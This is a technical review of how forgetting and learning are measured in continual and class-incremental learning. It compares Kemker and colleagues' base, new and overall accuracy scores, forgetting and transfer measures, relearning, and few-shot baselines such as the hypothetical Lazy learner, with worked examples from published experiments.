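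The full accuracy matrix shows which tasks a model has forgotten, so *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning* prints such matrices alongside its average and final accuracies. Printing the matrix becomes impractical for long sequences. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) trains language models on 100 tasks in a row, which fills 5,050 cells of the matrix, and condenses them into three averages: accuracy on each task right after the model learned it, accuracy on every task at the end, and the drop from each task's best accuracy to its final one. None of these averages treats the first task separately, so a loss in the middle of the sequence counts as much as one at the start.

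## What the three accuracies showed in the first experiments

Kemker and colleagues tested their three scores on six small networks. The networks are long out of date, but they failed in such different ways that the results still show clearly what each score measures.

### Six networks and three designs

The experiments used three data sets. MNIST contains handwritten digits in 10 classes, CUB-200 contains pictures of 200 bird species, and AudioSet contains ten-second sound clips from YouTube, from which Kemker and colleagues took 100 classes. Only the MNIST networks took raw data as input. For the birds, ResNet-50, a large network pre-trained on ordinary photographs, turned each picture into 2,048 numbers, and a similar network turned each sound clip into 1,280. These features never changed, so only the small classifier that used them could learn or forget. A classifier with two hidden layers,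 trained offline on all the data, reached 62.1% accuracy on CUB-200 and 46.1% on AudioSet.

The tasks came in three designs:

- In the permutation design, every task contains the same data and the same classes, but with the input numbers shuffled into a new order for each task. All tasks are therefore equally large and equally hard.
- In the one-class design, the base set has half the classes, and each later task adds a single class. That makes 5 later tasks on MNIST, 100 on CUB-200 and 50 on AudioSet.
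- In the two-modality design, the network learns the birds and then the sounds, or the sounds and then the birds.

Apart from a plain network, each method stood for a different idea about how to prevent forgetting.

| Method | Protection against forgetting | Size on CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | None | 4 MB |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | Penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks | 8 MB |
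| PathNet | Searches for a good path through the network for each task, then freezes the weights on it | 7 MB |
| GeppNet | Arranges inputs on a grid with similar ones close together, updates the grid only for unfamiliar inputs, and replays old training data | 53 MB |
| GeppNet+STM | Puts unfamiliar inputs in a short-term buffer and trains on them in periodic "sleep" phases | 56 MB |
| FEL (fixed expansion layer) | Adds a large, sparse layer of fixed weights, so that each input changes only some of the trainable weights | 6 MB |

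All six models had roughly the same number of trainable weights, but the two GeppNets were bigger because they stored all the training data. They also took far longer to train. In the one-class design on CUB-200, GeppNet took about 19 hours and the plain network took 15 minutes. None of the three accuracies measures model size or training time.

### Keeping the base set and learning little else

On permuted AudioSet, GeppNet scored 0.897 on Ω_base, 0.170 on Ω_new and 0.343 on Ω_all. It kept 90% of the reference accuracy on the first version of the data but got 17% right on each new version. The plain network did the opposite, scoring 0.186, 0.957 and 0.446 on the same measures. Because the tasks in this design are equally large, GeppNet's failure to learn the new versions also lowers Ω_all.

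Ω_all was a much weaker sign of failure when the tasks were single classes. GeppNet+STM scored (1.007, 0.355, 0.920) on AudioSet. It slightly beat the offline reference on the base set and came within 8% of it on overall accuracy, but it recognised only 35.5% of the clips from each newest class. The base set made up at least half of the classes at every test, so a network that matched the reference on the base set and learned nothing afterwards would still have scored an Ω_all of 0.69.

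Since Ω_new is a plain accuracy, GeppNet+STM's 35.5% should be compared with the offline network's 46.1%, which makes it about three quarters of what was achievable. The weakness is more serious on the birds, where the scores for (Ω_base, Ω_new, Ω_all) were (0.727, 0.232, 0.626) for GeppNet+STM and (0.628, 0.640, 0.585) for GeppNet. GeppNet+STM ranks first by Ω_all, although it recognised fewer than a quarter of the images of each new species and GeppNet recognised nearly two thirds.

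Kemker and colleagues suggested two reasons for this. GeppNet+STM trains only during its sleep phases, whereas GeppNet trains at every step. GeppNet+STM can also answer from its short-term buffer, but it empties the buffer at the end of each task, when the test takes place. They thought the method might do better in continuous use. Its low Ω_new therefore partly reflects the timing of the test.

A third possibility was that the grid was too small. The MNIST experiments in Gepperth and Karaoguz's GeppNet paper, *A Bio-Inspired Incremental Learning Architecture for Applied Perceptual Problems*, used 90 grid units per class. Kemker and colleagues used two to five, to keep the networks the same size. But when they allowed the network size to differ between methods, GeppNet+STM scored (0.803, 0.217, 0.686) on the birds and GeppNet scored (0.758, 0.558, 0.675). The gap in Ω_new remained, and GeppNet+STM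 still had the higher Ω_all despite learning less.

### Learning new classes and losing the old

When it added bird species one at a time, the plain network scored 0.020 on the base set, 1.000 on the new task and 0.031 overall. FEL scored 0.316, 1.000 and 0.361. Both classified every image of each newest species correctly, but a network that has just trained on only one species can do that by giving the same answer for every image.

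FEL's result depended heavily on its size. When Kemker and colleagues lifted the size limit, its base-set, new-task and overall scores on the bird dataset rose to 0.735, 0.976 and 0.672, while the model grew from 6 MB to 209 MB. They concluded that sparse coding alone may be impractical in a deployed system.

EWC failed at both on the birds, with (0.105, 0.000, 0.094). It kept a tenth of the reference accuracy on the base set and did not get a single image of a newest species right. EWC adds a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce:

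penalty = (λ/2) × [F_1 × (θ_1 − θ*_1)² + F_2 × (θ_2 − θ*_2)² + …]

Here θ_i is the current value of weight i, θ*_i is its value after the earlier tasks, F_i is an estimate of how important the weight was for those tasks, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. A penalty that is too strong would explain the failure to learn, but it should also have protected the base set. On AudioSet, EWC scored (0.021, 0.580, 0.034), so it learned some of the new material but forgot almost all of the base set. After the search for better sizes and settings, it scored (0.249, 0.000, 0.213) on AudioSet, so it had gone from forgetting to failing to learn. Changing EWC's settings can therefore reverse the diagnosis.

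Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, trace part of EWC's weakness to the way it estimates importance. For a weight in the final layer that feeds the output for class k, the estimate is the average over the training images of

(p_k − y_k)² × (∂z_k/∂w_k)²

where z_k is the score for class k, w_k is the weight, p_k is the probability that the network gives to the class, and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. A well-trained network gives the correct class a probability close to 1 and the others close to 0. The first factor is then almost zero for every class, so EWC treats even crucial weights as unimportant and lets later training overwrite them. Liu and Chang reverse the sign of the scores while calculating importance. With 50 base classes and five tasks of ten on a subset of ImageNet, a large photo collection, this raised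 final accuracy from 11.4% to 66.2%. Underestimated importance fits the forgetting on AudioSet. It does not explain why EWC learned none of the new birds.

### Rankings that changed with the design

The averages of Ω_all that Kemker and colleagues calculated over the data sets put a different method first in each design.

| Method | Two modalities | One new class at a time | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
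| Plain network | 0.600 | 0.085 | 0.594 |
| EWC | 0.913 | 0.087 | 0.586 |
| PathNet | 0.666 | not tested | 0.706 |
| GeppNet | 0.275 | 0.818 | 0.284 |
| GeppNet+STM | 0.222 | 0.790 | 0.229 |
| FEL | 0.453 | 0.347 | 0.234 |

GeppNet is the best method in the middle column and among the worst in the other two. EWC is clearly the best in the left column but nearly useless in the middle one. PathNet leads in the permutation design, but it has the advantage of being given the task that each test input belongs to.

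Kemker and colleagues guessed that EWC does well when the features of different tasks overlap little. They found that 22% of the CUB-200 features were non-redundant, compared with 10% for AudioSet and 5% for MNIST, and that EWC did better than PathNet on permuted CUB-200 but worse on the other two. These results fit the guess, but three data sets are too few to test it well.

The columns also aren't on quite the same scale. In the two-modality design, the published Ω_all values match the average of the two accuracies, each divided by its own offline accuracy, rather than the general formula for Ω_all. For example, the plain network learned the birds first and ended with 20.3% accuracy on them and 41.2% on the sounds. Dividing these by their offline accuracies, 62.1% and 46.1%, and averaging the results gives 0.61, the published figure.

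This calculation also helps resolve a contradiction in the results. The main table gives GeppNet+STM an Ω_new of 0.329 for sounds learned after birds, which would mean that it learned a fair amount, but the supplement gives 1.0%, which is chance level for 100 classes. Only the lower figure fits the published Ω_all of 0.026, and 0.329 is also FEL's score in the same column, so the main table probably contains a copying error. When GeppNet learned the sounds first, it kept them almost perfectly but scored 0.5% on the birds, which is also chance level.

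### FearNet

Kemker and Kanan built FearNet for the one-class design, with three parts modelled loosely on regions of the brain. A short-term store keeps the examples of recent classes and compares each test image with them. A long-term network classifies everything older. A third, small network selects which of the two to use for each image. After every ten new classes, FearNet goes through a sleep phase, in which the long-term network generates artificial examples of the old classes and trains on them together with the stored new ones. FearNet then empties the store. Because this happens only once every ten classes, FearNet can usually still use its store at test time, unlike GeppNet+STM.

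All the methods in the comparison worked on fixed features, so Kemker and Kanan rebuilt iCaRL to use them, with 20 stored examples per class. They also added a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores every training example and gives a test image the class of the most similar one. Each cell lists Ω_base, Ω_new and Ω_all.

| Method | AudioSet | CUB-200 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.655 / 0.269 / 0.613 | 0.746 / 0.434 / 0.694 | 0.878 / 0.648 / 0.879 |
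| GeppNet+STM | 0.941 / 0.372 / 0.861 | 0.764 / 0.204 / 0.645 | 0.866 / 0.408 / 0.800 |
| GeppNet | 0.932 / 0.499 / 0.879 | 0.727 / 0.558 / 0.645 | 0.833 / 0.529 / 0.754 |
| FEL | 0.491 / 1.000 / 0.456 | 0.702 / 0.976 / 0.641 | 0.707 / 0.999 / 0.619 |
| iCaRL | 0.740 / 0.487 / 0.733 | 0.942 / 0.547 / 0.864 | 0.746 / 0.807 / 0.749 |
| FearNet | 0.962 / 0.455 / 0.932 | 0.924 / 0.598 / 0.891 | 0.927 / 0.824 / 0.947 |

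FearNet has the highest Ω_all on all three data sets. Kemker and Kanan wrote that it also has the highest Ω_base on all three, but iCaRL's is slightly higher on CUB-200.

The CUB-200 results are the best argument for reporting the scores separately. GeppNet+STM, GeppNet and FEL look about equally good by Ω_all (0.645, 0.645 and 0.641) and have fairly similar Ω_base, but their Ω_new is 0.204, 0.558 and 0.976.

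The scores also give a rough estimate of how well each method remembered the species it added. The base species made up 69% of the classes on average over the 100 later tests, so they contribute about 0.69 × 0.702 = 0.48 of FEL's Ω_all of 0.641. The remaining 0.16 comes from the other 31% of the classes, which implies an accuracy of about 30% on them, half the reference accuracy of 59.8%. The same calculation gives 28% for GeppNet and 23% for GeppNet+STM. FEL had recognised 98% of the images of each species right after learning it, so it lost roughly two thirds of that accuracy. GeppNet lost about half, and GeppNet+STM learned little but retained it.

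Kemker and Kanan then used the scores to find FearNet's weak point. They replaced the small deciding network with an oracle that always chose the memory holding the right class. On AudioSet, Ω_new rose from 0.455 to 0.701, while Ω_base barely changed (0.962 to 0.970) and Ω_all rose from 0.932 to 0.972. The short-term store had evidently learned the new sounds well, but the deciding network often sent clips of them to the long-term network. The gains on CUB-200 and CIFAR-100 were smaller. Judged by Ω_all alone, the gap on AudioSet was only 0.04 and might not have seemed worth investigating.

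Kemker and Kanan varied the number of bird species that FearNet learned between sleep phases from 1 to 15. With less frequent sleep, FearNet retained the base set better, because each sleep phase changes the weights of the long-term network and causes it to lose a little old knowledge. But it did worse on the new species, because the short-term store had to distinguish more of them.

Two other experiments produced similar trade-offs. When Kemker and Kanan let iCaRL store 100 examples per class instead of 20, its Ω_base on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.746 to 0.842 and its Ω_new fell from 0.807 to 0.719. FearNet's generator normally uses a full description of how each class's features vary together. Simplifying this description shrank the model from 10.7 MB to 3.8 MB and changed its CIFAR-100 scores from (0.942, 0.805, 0.959) to (0.781, 0.877, 0.800). The main table gives (0.927, 0.824, 0.947) for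 the same standard FearNet on CIFAR-100, so differences of 0.02 between methods may mean nothing.

FearNet is also a real example of high base-set and new-task accuracy with low overall accuracy. It learned the 100 AudioSet classes as its base set, then the 100 CIFAR-100 classes one at a time, and scored (0.845, 0.903, 0.634). By the same estimate as for FEL, its accuracy on the added classes averaged only about a sixth of the reference, although it had recognised 90% of the images in each class at first. The scores are more consistent with FearNet learning the new classes and then losing them, or merely favouring whichever class came last, than with Kemker and Kanan's explanation that a model with a poor start on its base set struggles to learn new information. With CIFAR-100 as the base set instead, it scored (0.995, 0.693, 0.854).

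A method's scores depend on the size of the base set. Kemker and Kanan varied it from 10 to 150 bird species and found that Ω_base and Ω_all rose with its size, while Ω_new changed little. A larger base set gives the long-term network more to learn from at the start and leaves fewer sleep phases to disturb it. Ω_all values from experiments with base sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable, even if the experiments use the same birds.

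### Why the rankings have dated

A measure that fails to separate FEL from GeppNet+STM on the bird data would fail on any pair of methods with similar profiles, so the 2018 results are good evidence about the measures. They are poor evidence about which methods work now, because the classifiers were tiny, the one-class tasks are an extreme case, and the features came from a network that is weak by current standards.

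TAP, a method by Wang and colleagues that uses frozen CLIP features, reached a final accuracy of 82.5% on CUB-200 with half the species in the base set. SimpleCIL, which stores the average CLIP feature vector of each class and picks the closest one, reached 77.7%. The offline network of 2018 reached 62.1%. That figure averages over species and the new ones over images, so the comparison is inexact, but the difference in averaging is unlikely to explain a 15-point gap. SimpleCIL's final accuracy was the same when the species arrived in ten equal tasks, because adding a class does not change the stored averages of the others. Better features have solved much of the problem that GeppNet and FEL were meant to solve, at least for bird photographs.

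EWC is still used, mostly as a baseline. *Fishers for Free* (2025) tests it only in the task-incremental setting, citing its poor results when the model has to choose among all classes. Liu and Chang also compared the original EWC with their corrected version on a model that learned four image-and-text tasks, such as answering questions about a picture. They reported new-task accuracy separately, and the two versions were within 0.2 points of each other on every task. After the last task, overall accuracy was 43.0% for the original and 52.6% for the corrected version, so almost all of the gain came from less forgetting.

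## The case for measuring forgetting and learning as changes in accuracy

Liu and Chang could trace their gain to less forgetting because they compared the accuracy on each task right after training with the accuracy at the end. Many researchers measure forgetting as the difference between these two cells of the accuracy matrix. A final accuracy of 60% on a task is ambiguous, because the model may have learned the task to 60% and kept all of it, or learned it to 90% and lost a third. The difference distinguishes these cases.

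### Transfer, forgetting and intransigence

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed two measures of change to go with average accuracy. Backward transfer is the effect of later training on earlier tasks. Forward transfer is the effect of earlier training on a task the model has not yet trained on. Calculating forward transfer requires a baseline b_i, the accuracy on task i of a network with random weights.

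backward transfer = [(a(T,1) − a(1,1)) + … + (a(T,T−1) − a(T−1,T−1))] / (T − 1)

forward transfer = [(a(1,2) − b_2) + … + (a(T−1,T) − b_T)] / (T − 1)

Negative backward transfer means that the model forgot. Positive backward transfer means that later tasks helped with earlier ones.

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, compared the final accuracy on a task with the best accuracy at any earlier point:

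forgetting of task i = highest of a(1,i), …, a(T−1,i), minus a(T,i)

The forgetting score is the mean over the T − 1 earlier tasks. It is paired with intransigence, the inability to learn a new task. For task k, intransigence is a*_k − a(k,k), where a*_k is the accuracy on task k of a reference model trained on all the data up to that task. Learning accuracy, the mean of the diagonal entries a(k,k), is a simpler measure of learning that needs no reference model. It differs from Ω_new only in including the base set.

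The matrix below is invented and has four tasks. Each task contains the same ten digits, rotated by a different angle, so the model can try to classify digits at an angle before training on it. A model with random weights has 10% accuracy.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 70% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| After task 2 | 80% | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| After task 3 | 60% | 75% | 90% | 50% |
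| After task 4 | 50% | 70% | 60% | 80% |

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average final accuracy | (50 + 70 + 60 + 80) / 4 | 65% |
| Learning accuracy | (70 + 80 + 90 + 80) / 4 | 80% |
| Backward transfer | (−20 − 10 − 30) / 3 | −20 points |
| Forgetting | (30 + 10 + 30) / 3 | 23.3 points |
| Forward transfer | (20 + 30 + 40) / 3 | +30 points |
| Intransigence on tasks 2 to 4, if the reference scores 90% on each | (10 + 0 + 10) / 3 | 6.7 points |

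The first column shows an example from Chaudhry and colleagues. Accuracy on task 1 rises from 70% to 80% while the model learns task 2, then falls to 50%. The loss is 20 points measured by backward transfer and 30 points measured by forgetting. They preferred forgetting because backward transfer leaves out any change between the first and last measurements.

This form of forward transfer requires accuracies above the diagonal, which a class-incremental classifier does not have. Chaudhry and colleagues instead say that positive forward transfer occurs when intransigence is negative, that is, when the incremental learner is more accurate than the reference model on a new task.

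### Losing a task or never learning it

The four imagined learners from the comparison of Ω scores show the main advantage of measuring changes in accuracy. They trained on a base set of 50 classes and five tasks of 10 classes each.

| | Final overall accuracy | Learning accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner 1 (keeps the base set, learns nothing else) | 40% | 13.3% | 0 |
| Learner 2 (knows only the newest task) | 10% | 100% | 100 |
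| Learner 3 (60% on everything) | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Learner 4 (keeps the base set and the newest task) | 48% | 80% | 64 |

The forgetting measure averages over every earlier task, so it shows learner 4's loss of the four middle tasks, which its Ω scores did not. The table also separates learner 1, which never learned the new classes, from learner 4, which learned and then lost them.

Many recent papers therefore report average accuracy, forgetting and new-task accuracy together. In *Continual-NExT*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a text-and-image model on six tasks in a row, including answering questions about pictures and editing images. Ordinary fine-tuning of a small set of added weights gave an average final accuracy of 42.23%, forgetting of 20.36 points and new-task accuracy of 59.19%. Their method, MAGE, gave an average final accuracy of 49.58%, forgetting of 12.26 points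 and new-task accuracy of 59.79%. MAGE learned new tasks hardly any better, so its lead of about seven points in final accuracy comes almost entirely from forgetting less.

Two of these three numbers determine the third. The final accuracy on each task equals its accuracy right after training plus the change since then, and averaging over all T tasks gives

average final accuracy = learning accuracy + (T − 1)/T × backward transfer

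In the invented matrix, this is 80 − 0.75 × 20 = 65. For ordinary fine-tuning in Qiao and colleagues' experiment, 59.19 − 5/6 × 20.36 gives the reported 42.23, up to rounding. The equation holds only if average accuracy is the plain mean over tasks and losses are measured from the diagonal. If forgetting is measured from the best earlier accuracy instead, the same calculation gives only an upper limit on learning accuracy (82.5% instead of 80% in the matrix). *CLeAN* (2026) reports average accuracy and average forgetting and treats the two together as a comprehensive evaluation. This leaves out less than it seems to, because a reader who knows to do the calculation can recover new-task accuracy, at least roughly.

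The base, new and overall scores are not redundant in this way. They also handle a large base set better than forgetting does, because forgetting gives every task equal weight regardless of its size. If learner 4 had lost only the base set, its forgetting would have been 80/5 = 16 points instead of 64, although it would have lost 50 classes instead of 40. In the one-class experiments on CUB-200, the base set would be one of 100 earlier tasks, so losing half of all the species could add at most one point to forgetting. Overall accuracy has the opposite fault, because the newest class barely affects it.

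*Essentials for Class Incremental Learning* (2021) avoids the dilution by measuring the drop in accuracy on the first task alone. Like Ω_base, this measure misses the middle tasks because it covers only the first, but it doesn't use a reference accuracy. Assessing both the base set and the middle tasks requires the base-set drop as well as the average.

### Low forgetting through poor learning

Learner 1 has a perfect forgetting score because it had almost no accuracy to lose, and the same thing happens in real experiments. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained several methods on 20 tasks of rotated digits. One method gave each task its own small network with a twentieth of the hidden units, so later training could not reduce accuracy on earlier tasks. The table gives the results after five passes through each task's data. The last column is calculated from the equation above.

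| Method | Average final accuracy | Backward transfer | Learning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, no protection | 43% | −40 points | 81% |
| Separate small networks | 67% | 0 | 67% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 61% | −11 points | 71% |
| Gradient Episodic Memory, their replay-based method | 89% | −2 points | 91% |

The separate networks rank above Gradient Episodic Memory on backward transfer alone, although Gradient Episodic Memory is 22 points more accurate. EWC loses 11 points of accuracy where the unprotected network loses 40, but it also learns each task about ten points less accurately. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato advised using backward transfer, along with forward transfer, to choose between models of similar average accuracy, and did not intend it to rank methods by itself.

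Chaudhry and colleagues report forgetting and intransigence side by side. They argue that if a method can only reduce one by increasing the other, then either the network has run out of capacity or the method uses that capacity badly.

### Drops in points and drops in proportion

When forgetting is measured as the drop in accuracy, a fall from 100% to 80% counts as 20 points and a fall from 40% to 30% counts as 10, even though the first model lost a fifth of its accuracy and the second lost a quarter. This measure penalises models that learned well, because they have more accuracy to lose. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Importance of Being Lazy* that this has led to misleading conclusions about whether larger networks forget less, since networks of different sizes also differ in how well they learn. They use the average relative drop instead.

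*Rethinking the Stability-Plasticity Trade-off in Continual Learning from an Architectural Perspective* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports both absolute and relative forgetting. It compares a standard 18-layer network with a shallower, wider one of about the same size on 100 ImageNet classes split into ten tasks. The wide network had lower new-task accuracy (83.44% against 86.41%) and less forgetting (33.16 points against 35.76), and Lu and colleagues conclude that width favours stability. But if the wide network had lost the same proportion of its accuracy as the standard one, it would have forgotten only about 34.5 points because it learned less to begin with. That accounts for nearly half of the difference in forgetting. The wide network also had lower relative forgetting (39.15% against 41.09%), but that gap is about as large as the variation between runs.

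Relative forgetting doesn't remove the need for a measure of learning. Among the 11 methods that Wu and colleagues trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, COPE had the lowest relative forgetting, 13.64%, but came seventh in final accuracy, with 30.81%. MOSE had relative forgetting of 33.47% but came first in final accuracy, with 44.18%. Relative forgetting is also unstable when a model has learned little. A fall from 4% to 2% counts as 50% forgetting, although it may be noise.

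Papers also use different starting points. Lu and colleagues divide by the best earlier accuracy, while *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) divides by the accuracy right after training. On the invented matrix, the two versions give 27.8% and 24.8%.

### Lost knowledge or a harder test

Masana and colleagues preferred average accuracy to forgetting because forgetting in a class-incremental test also reflects the growing number of classes. They described forgetting and intransigence as measures from task-incremental learning, but Chaudhry and colleagues had defined them for both task-incremental and class-incremental tests and considered the latter more practical.

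In *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021) still measured forgetting, but with a different test. Their cumulative accuracy for task k is measured on images of all classes from tasks 1 to k, and the model chooses only among those classes. The test for k = 2 is therefore the same after task 10 as after task 2, so any fall in accuracy must come from a change in the model. Cumulative forgetting is the drop from the best cumulative accuracy to the current one.

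They applied both measures to a replay method on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks. After each task, the method also retrained the head on an equal number of stored images per class to reduce its bias towards new classes.

| Stored images per class | Ordinary forgetting | Cumulative forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 69.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 56.0 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 28.8 | 0.4 |

The model reached a final accuracy of 40.55% when it stored 20 images per class and 66.8% when it could store all the old data. Ordinary forgetting suggests that much of this gap is lost knowledge, while cumulative forgetting suggests that almost none of it is. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues concluded that the model never learned good enough features, partly because tasks learned one at a time help each other too little.

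The cumulative test can be too lenient, however. *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026) describes a network that learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, with EWC to reduce forgetting. When it could choose only among the old digits, it classified 84.4% of their images correctly, which is its cumulative accuracy for task 1. When it could choose among all ten, it labelled 98.7% of the same images as new digits. It could still tell a 2 from a 3, but it gave the new digits higher scores than either, and a user would call that forgetting.

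Ordinary forgetting measures the accuracy that users lose, while cumulative forgetting comes closer to measuring the knowledge that the network has lost. The difference matters for choosing a remedy, because correcting the scores in the head may restore much of the accuracy if most of the old knowledge remains, but lost features need retraining on old data.

### Retention and relearning

*The Gentle Collapse* (2026) points out that, even on a fixed test, a fall in accuracy does not show whether a class is slightly forgotten or completely displaced. The correct answer may have dropped from first place to second, or to last. The paper proposes six finer measures, including the rank of the correct class in the model's predictions.

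Relearning measures forgetting by training time. Ashley and colleagues trained small networks on two classes of digits until they held 90% accuracy for five steps in a row, then on two other classes, then on the first pair again and finally on the second pair. Relearning compares the lengths of the first and third phases. A network that learns the first pair much faster the second time has kept something, even if its accuracy had dropped to zero. Psychologists measured human forgetting this way before anyone applied the method to neural networks. It suits systems that cannot avoid forgetting but have to recover quickly.

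On pictures of clothing, every network scored below 0.1% on the first pair of classes after training on the second, so retention could not rank the four optimisers. Relearning still separated them, and stochastic gradient descent ranked first, as it had on the digits.

Ashley and colleagues also tried two measures of the training process. Activation overlap measures how much different images activate the same units. RMSProp had the second-highest overlap on the digits, which should mean heavy forgetting, yet it had the best retention. Pairwise interference measures how much one training step on one example changes the error on another. Stochastic gradient descent did well by this measure on the digits and in one reinforcement-learning problem, but came last in a second.

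They recommend reporting at least one retention measure and one relearning measure. The networks were small, so the ranking of optimisers may not carry over to large models. The disagreement between the measures is a stronger result, because a single clear case is enough to show that they measure different things. Backward transfer, forgetting and their relative versions all measure retention, so a paper that reports only these provides no evidence on relearning.

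### Gains and losses in language models

Developers who fine-tune a language model usually have only two rows of the matrix, for the model before and after training, so the measures of change reduce to a gain and a drop. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) define the gain as the rise in accuracy on the target task and the drop as the average fall in accuracy on other tasks, including mathematics and resistance to harmful requests. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers. On Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters, reinforcement learning made similar gains with much smaller drops. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), supervised fine-tuning lowered general capability scores by 33.2 points on average.

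In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) dispute the claim that training on outside examples causes the forgetting. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to use software tools and compared two settings of supervised fine-tuning. The setting with the lower learning rate (the size of each weight change) and smaller batches gained 1.03 points less on the new task, which is one question on the 97-question test, but retained 9.27 points more of the earlier abilities. Someone choosing by new-task accuracy alone would have picked the setting that forgot more.

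Chen and colleagues also found that lowering the learning rate of supervised fine-tuning reduced forgetting, but its gain on the new task still fell short of reinforcement learning's, even with more training. Joshi and colleagues reran the case in which Chen and colleagues had seen supervised fine-tuning forget the most, and found a setting that matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere. This suggests that a gain and a drop measured at one setting depend on that setting as much as on the method. *RL's Razor* (2025) therefore trains each method with many settings and compares the curves of best trade-offs between new-task and earlier performance. It still finds an advantage for reinforcement learning.

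Choosing one model from such a curve again requires deciding how much forgetting a given gain is worth. Joshi and colleagues add the gain on the new task to the change in average accuracy over nine groups of earlier abilities, so a nine-point loss in a single group, such as refusing harmful prompts, cancels out a one-point gain on the new task. Their alternative is to set a maximum acceptable drop and choose the model with the largest gain within it, so the developer must state in advance how much forgetting is tolerable. They also picked new tasks on which the original models did poorly, because a model with little left to learn could seem to retain everything just because it barely changed.

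## Whether high overall accuracy shows that new classes were learned

Overall accuracy can be high even when a model has learned none of the new classes. It weights old and new classes by their number of test images, and on many benchmarks most of those images come from the base set. *Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning from an Open-Set Perspective* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with 60 base classes and a first task of 5 new ones. A model that gets every base image right and every new image wrong has an overall accuracy of 60/65, or 92.3%.

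Peng and colleagues work on few-shot class-incremental learning, where the base set has plenty of training images but each later class has only a few, often five. The base set has to be large because the backbone gets nearly all its training there. The usual benchmarks put 60 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 or miniImageNet (another collection of small photographs) in the base set and add the rest in eight tasks of five classes each. For CUB-200, the base set has 100 bird species, and the other 100 are added in ten tasks of ten.

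If base classes make up a share w of the test images, a model that recognises only those classes scores at most w. An overall accuracy A above w therefore guarantees an accuracy of at least (A − w) / (1 − w) on the added classes. TAP, the method of Wang and colleagues, reached an average final accuracy of 80.57% with half the classes in the base set, so its accuracy on the added classes was at least about 61%, even if it made no mistakes on the base set.

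Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency-Driven Calibration and Matching for Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning*, list the final accuracies of 18 methods on miniImageNet, and the best is 59.92%. Base classes make up 60% of the test images, so a method could score 60% by classifying only those images correctly. None of these scores therefore proves by itself that a method learned anything after the base set.

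### The Lazy learner

In *Rethinking Few-shot Class-incremental Learning*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) imagined a learner called Lazy on the benchmark with 60 base classes and eight later tasks of five classes each. Like learner 1 in the Ω examples, Lazy keeps its accuracy on the base classes, here 85%, and learns nothing afterward. After m later tasks, its overall accuracy is 85 × 60 / (60 + 5m)%.

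| Later tasks | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 85.0% | 78.5% | 72.9% | 68.0% | 63.8% | 60.0% | 56.7% | 53.7% | 51.0% |

Lazy's average incremental accuracy is 65.5%, and its forgetting is zero. Tang and colleagues re-ran 13 published methods on miniImageNet and got average incremental accuracies between 52.6% and 67.9%. Lazy would have beaten 11 of the 13 on that measure and seven on final accuracy.

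The comparison favors Lazy, however, because none of the 13 methods reached 85% on the base set. Their accuracies there ranged from 63.6% to 84.2%. It is fairer to compare each method with a lazy copy of itself, which keeps the same base-set accuracy and learns nothing more. On this benchmark, a lazy copy's average incremental accuracy is always 77% of its starting accuracy. Twelve of the 13 methods beat their lazy copies by 1.0 to 4.3 points, and one scored 0.3 points lower. So most of the methods gained from the later tasks, but the gain was a few points in a score of around 60, and a model could have had the rest by stopping after the base set.

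Real few-shot learners do behave somewhat like Lazy. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Mitigating Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning*, measured accuracy on the 40 added classes of miniImageNet after the last task. It was 14.9% for CEC, which freezes its backbone after the base set, and 31.3% for NC-FSCIL, one of the strongest methods at the time. They also plotted the features of a backbone trained only on base classes and found images of new classes scattered over the regions that base classes occupy. Models therefore tend to mistake new classes for base classes. *SAFA-SNN* (2025), a paper on networks for small devices, reports that its models did this much more often than the reverse.

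Tang and colleagues also imagined two opposite cases. Greedy starts with 85% accuracy on the base set and then behaves like learner 2, which is accurate only on the newest task. Its average incremental accuracy is 14.9%. Greedy-NF (for "non-forget") keeps 100% accuracy on every added class but forgets the base set completely, and it averages 32.4%.

### Giving the new classes more weight

Peng and colleagues propose reporting the harmonic mean, 2bn / (b + n), alongside overall accuracy, where b is accuracy on the base classes and n is accuracy on all classes added since. The harmonic mean is 0 for Lazy and both Greedy learners. A score of 0 shows that a learner fails completely on either the base or the added classes, but it cannot be used to rank learners that fail this way.

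*Class-Incremental Learning with Strong Pre-trained Models* (Wu, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the mean of the task accuracies, which gives every task equal weight. Lazy scores 85/2, or 42.5%, after its first new task and 85/9, or 9.4%, at the end, so this score depends heavily on how many tasks the benchmark divides the new classes into.

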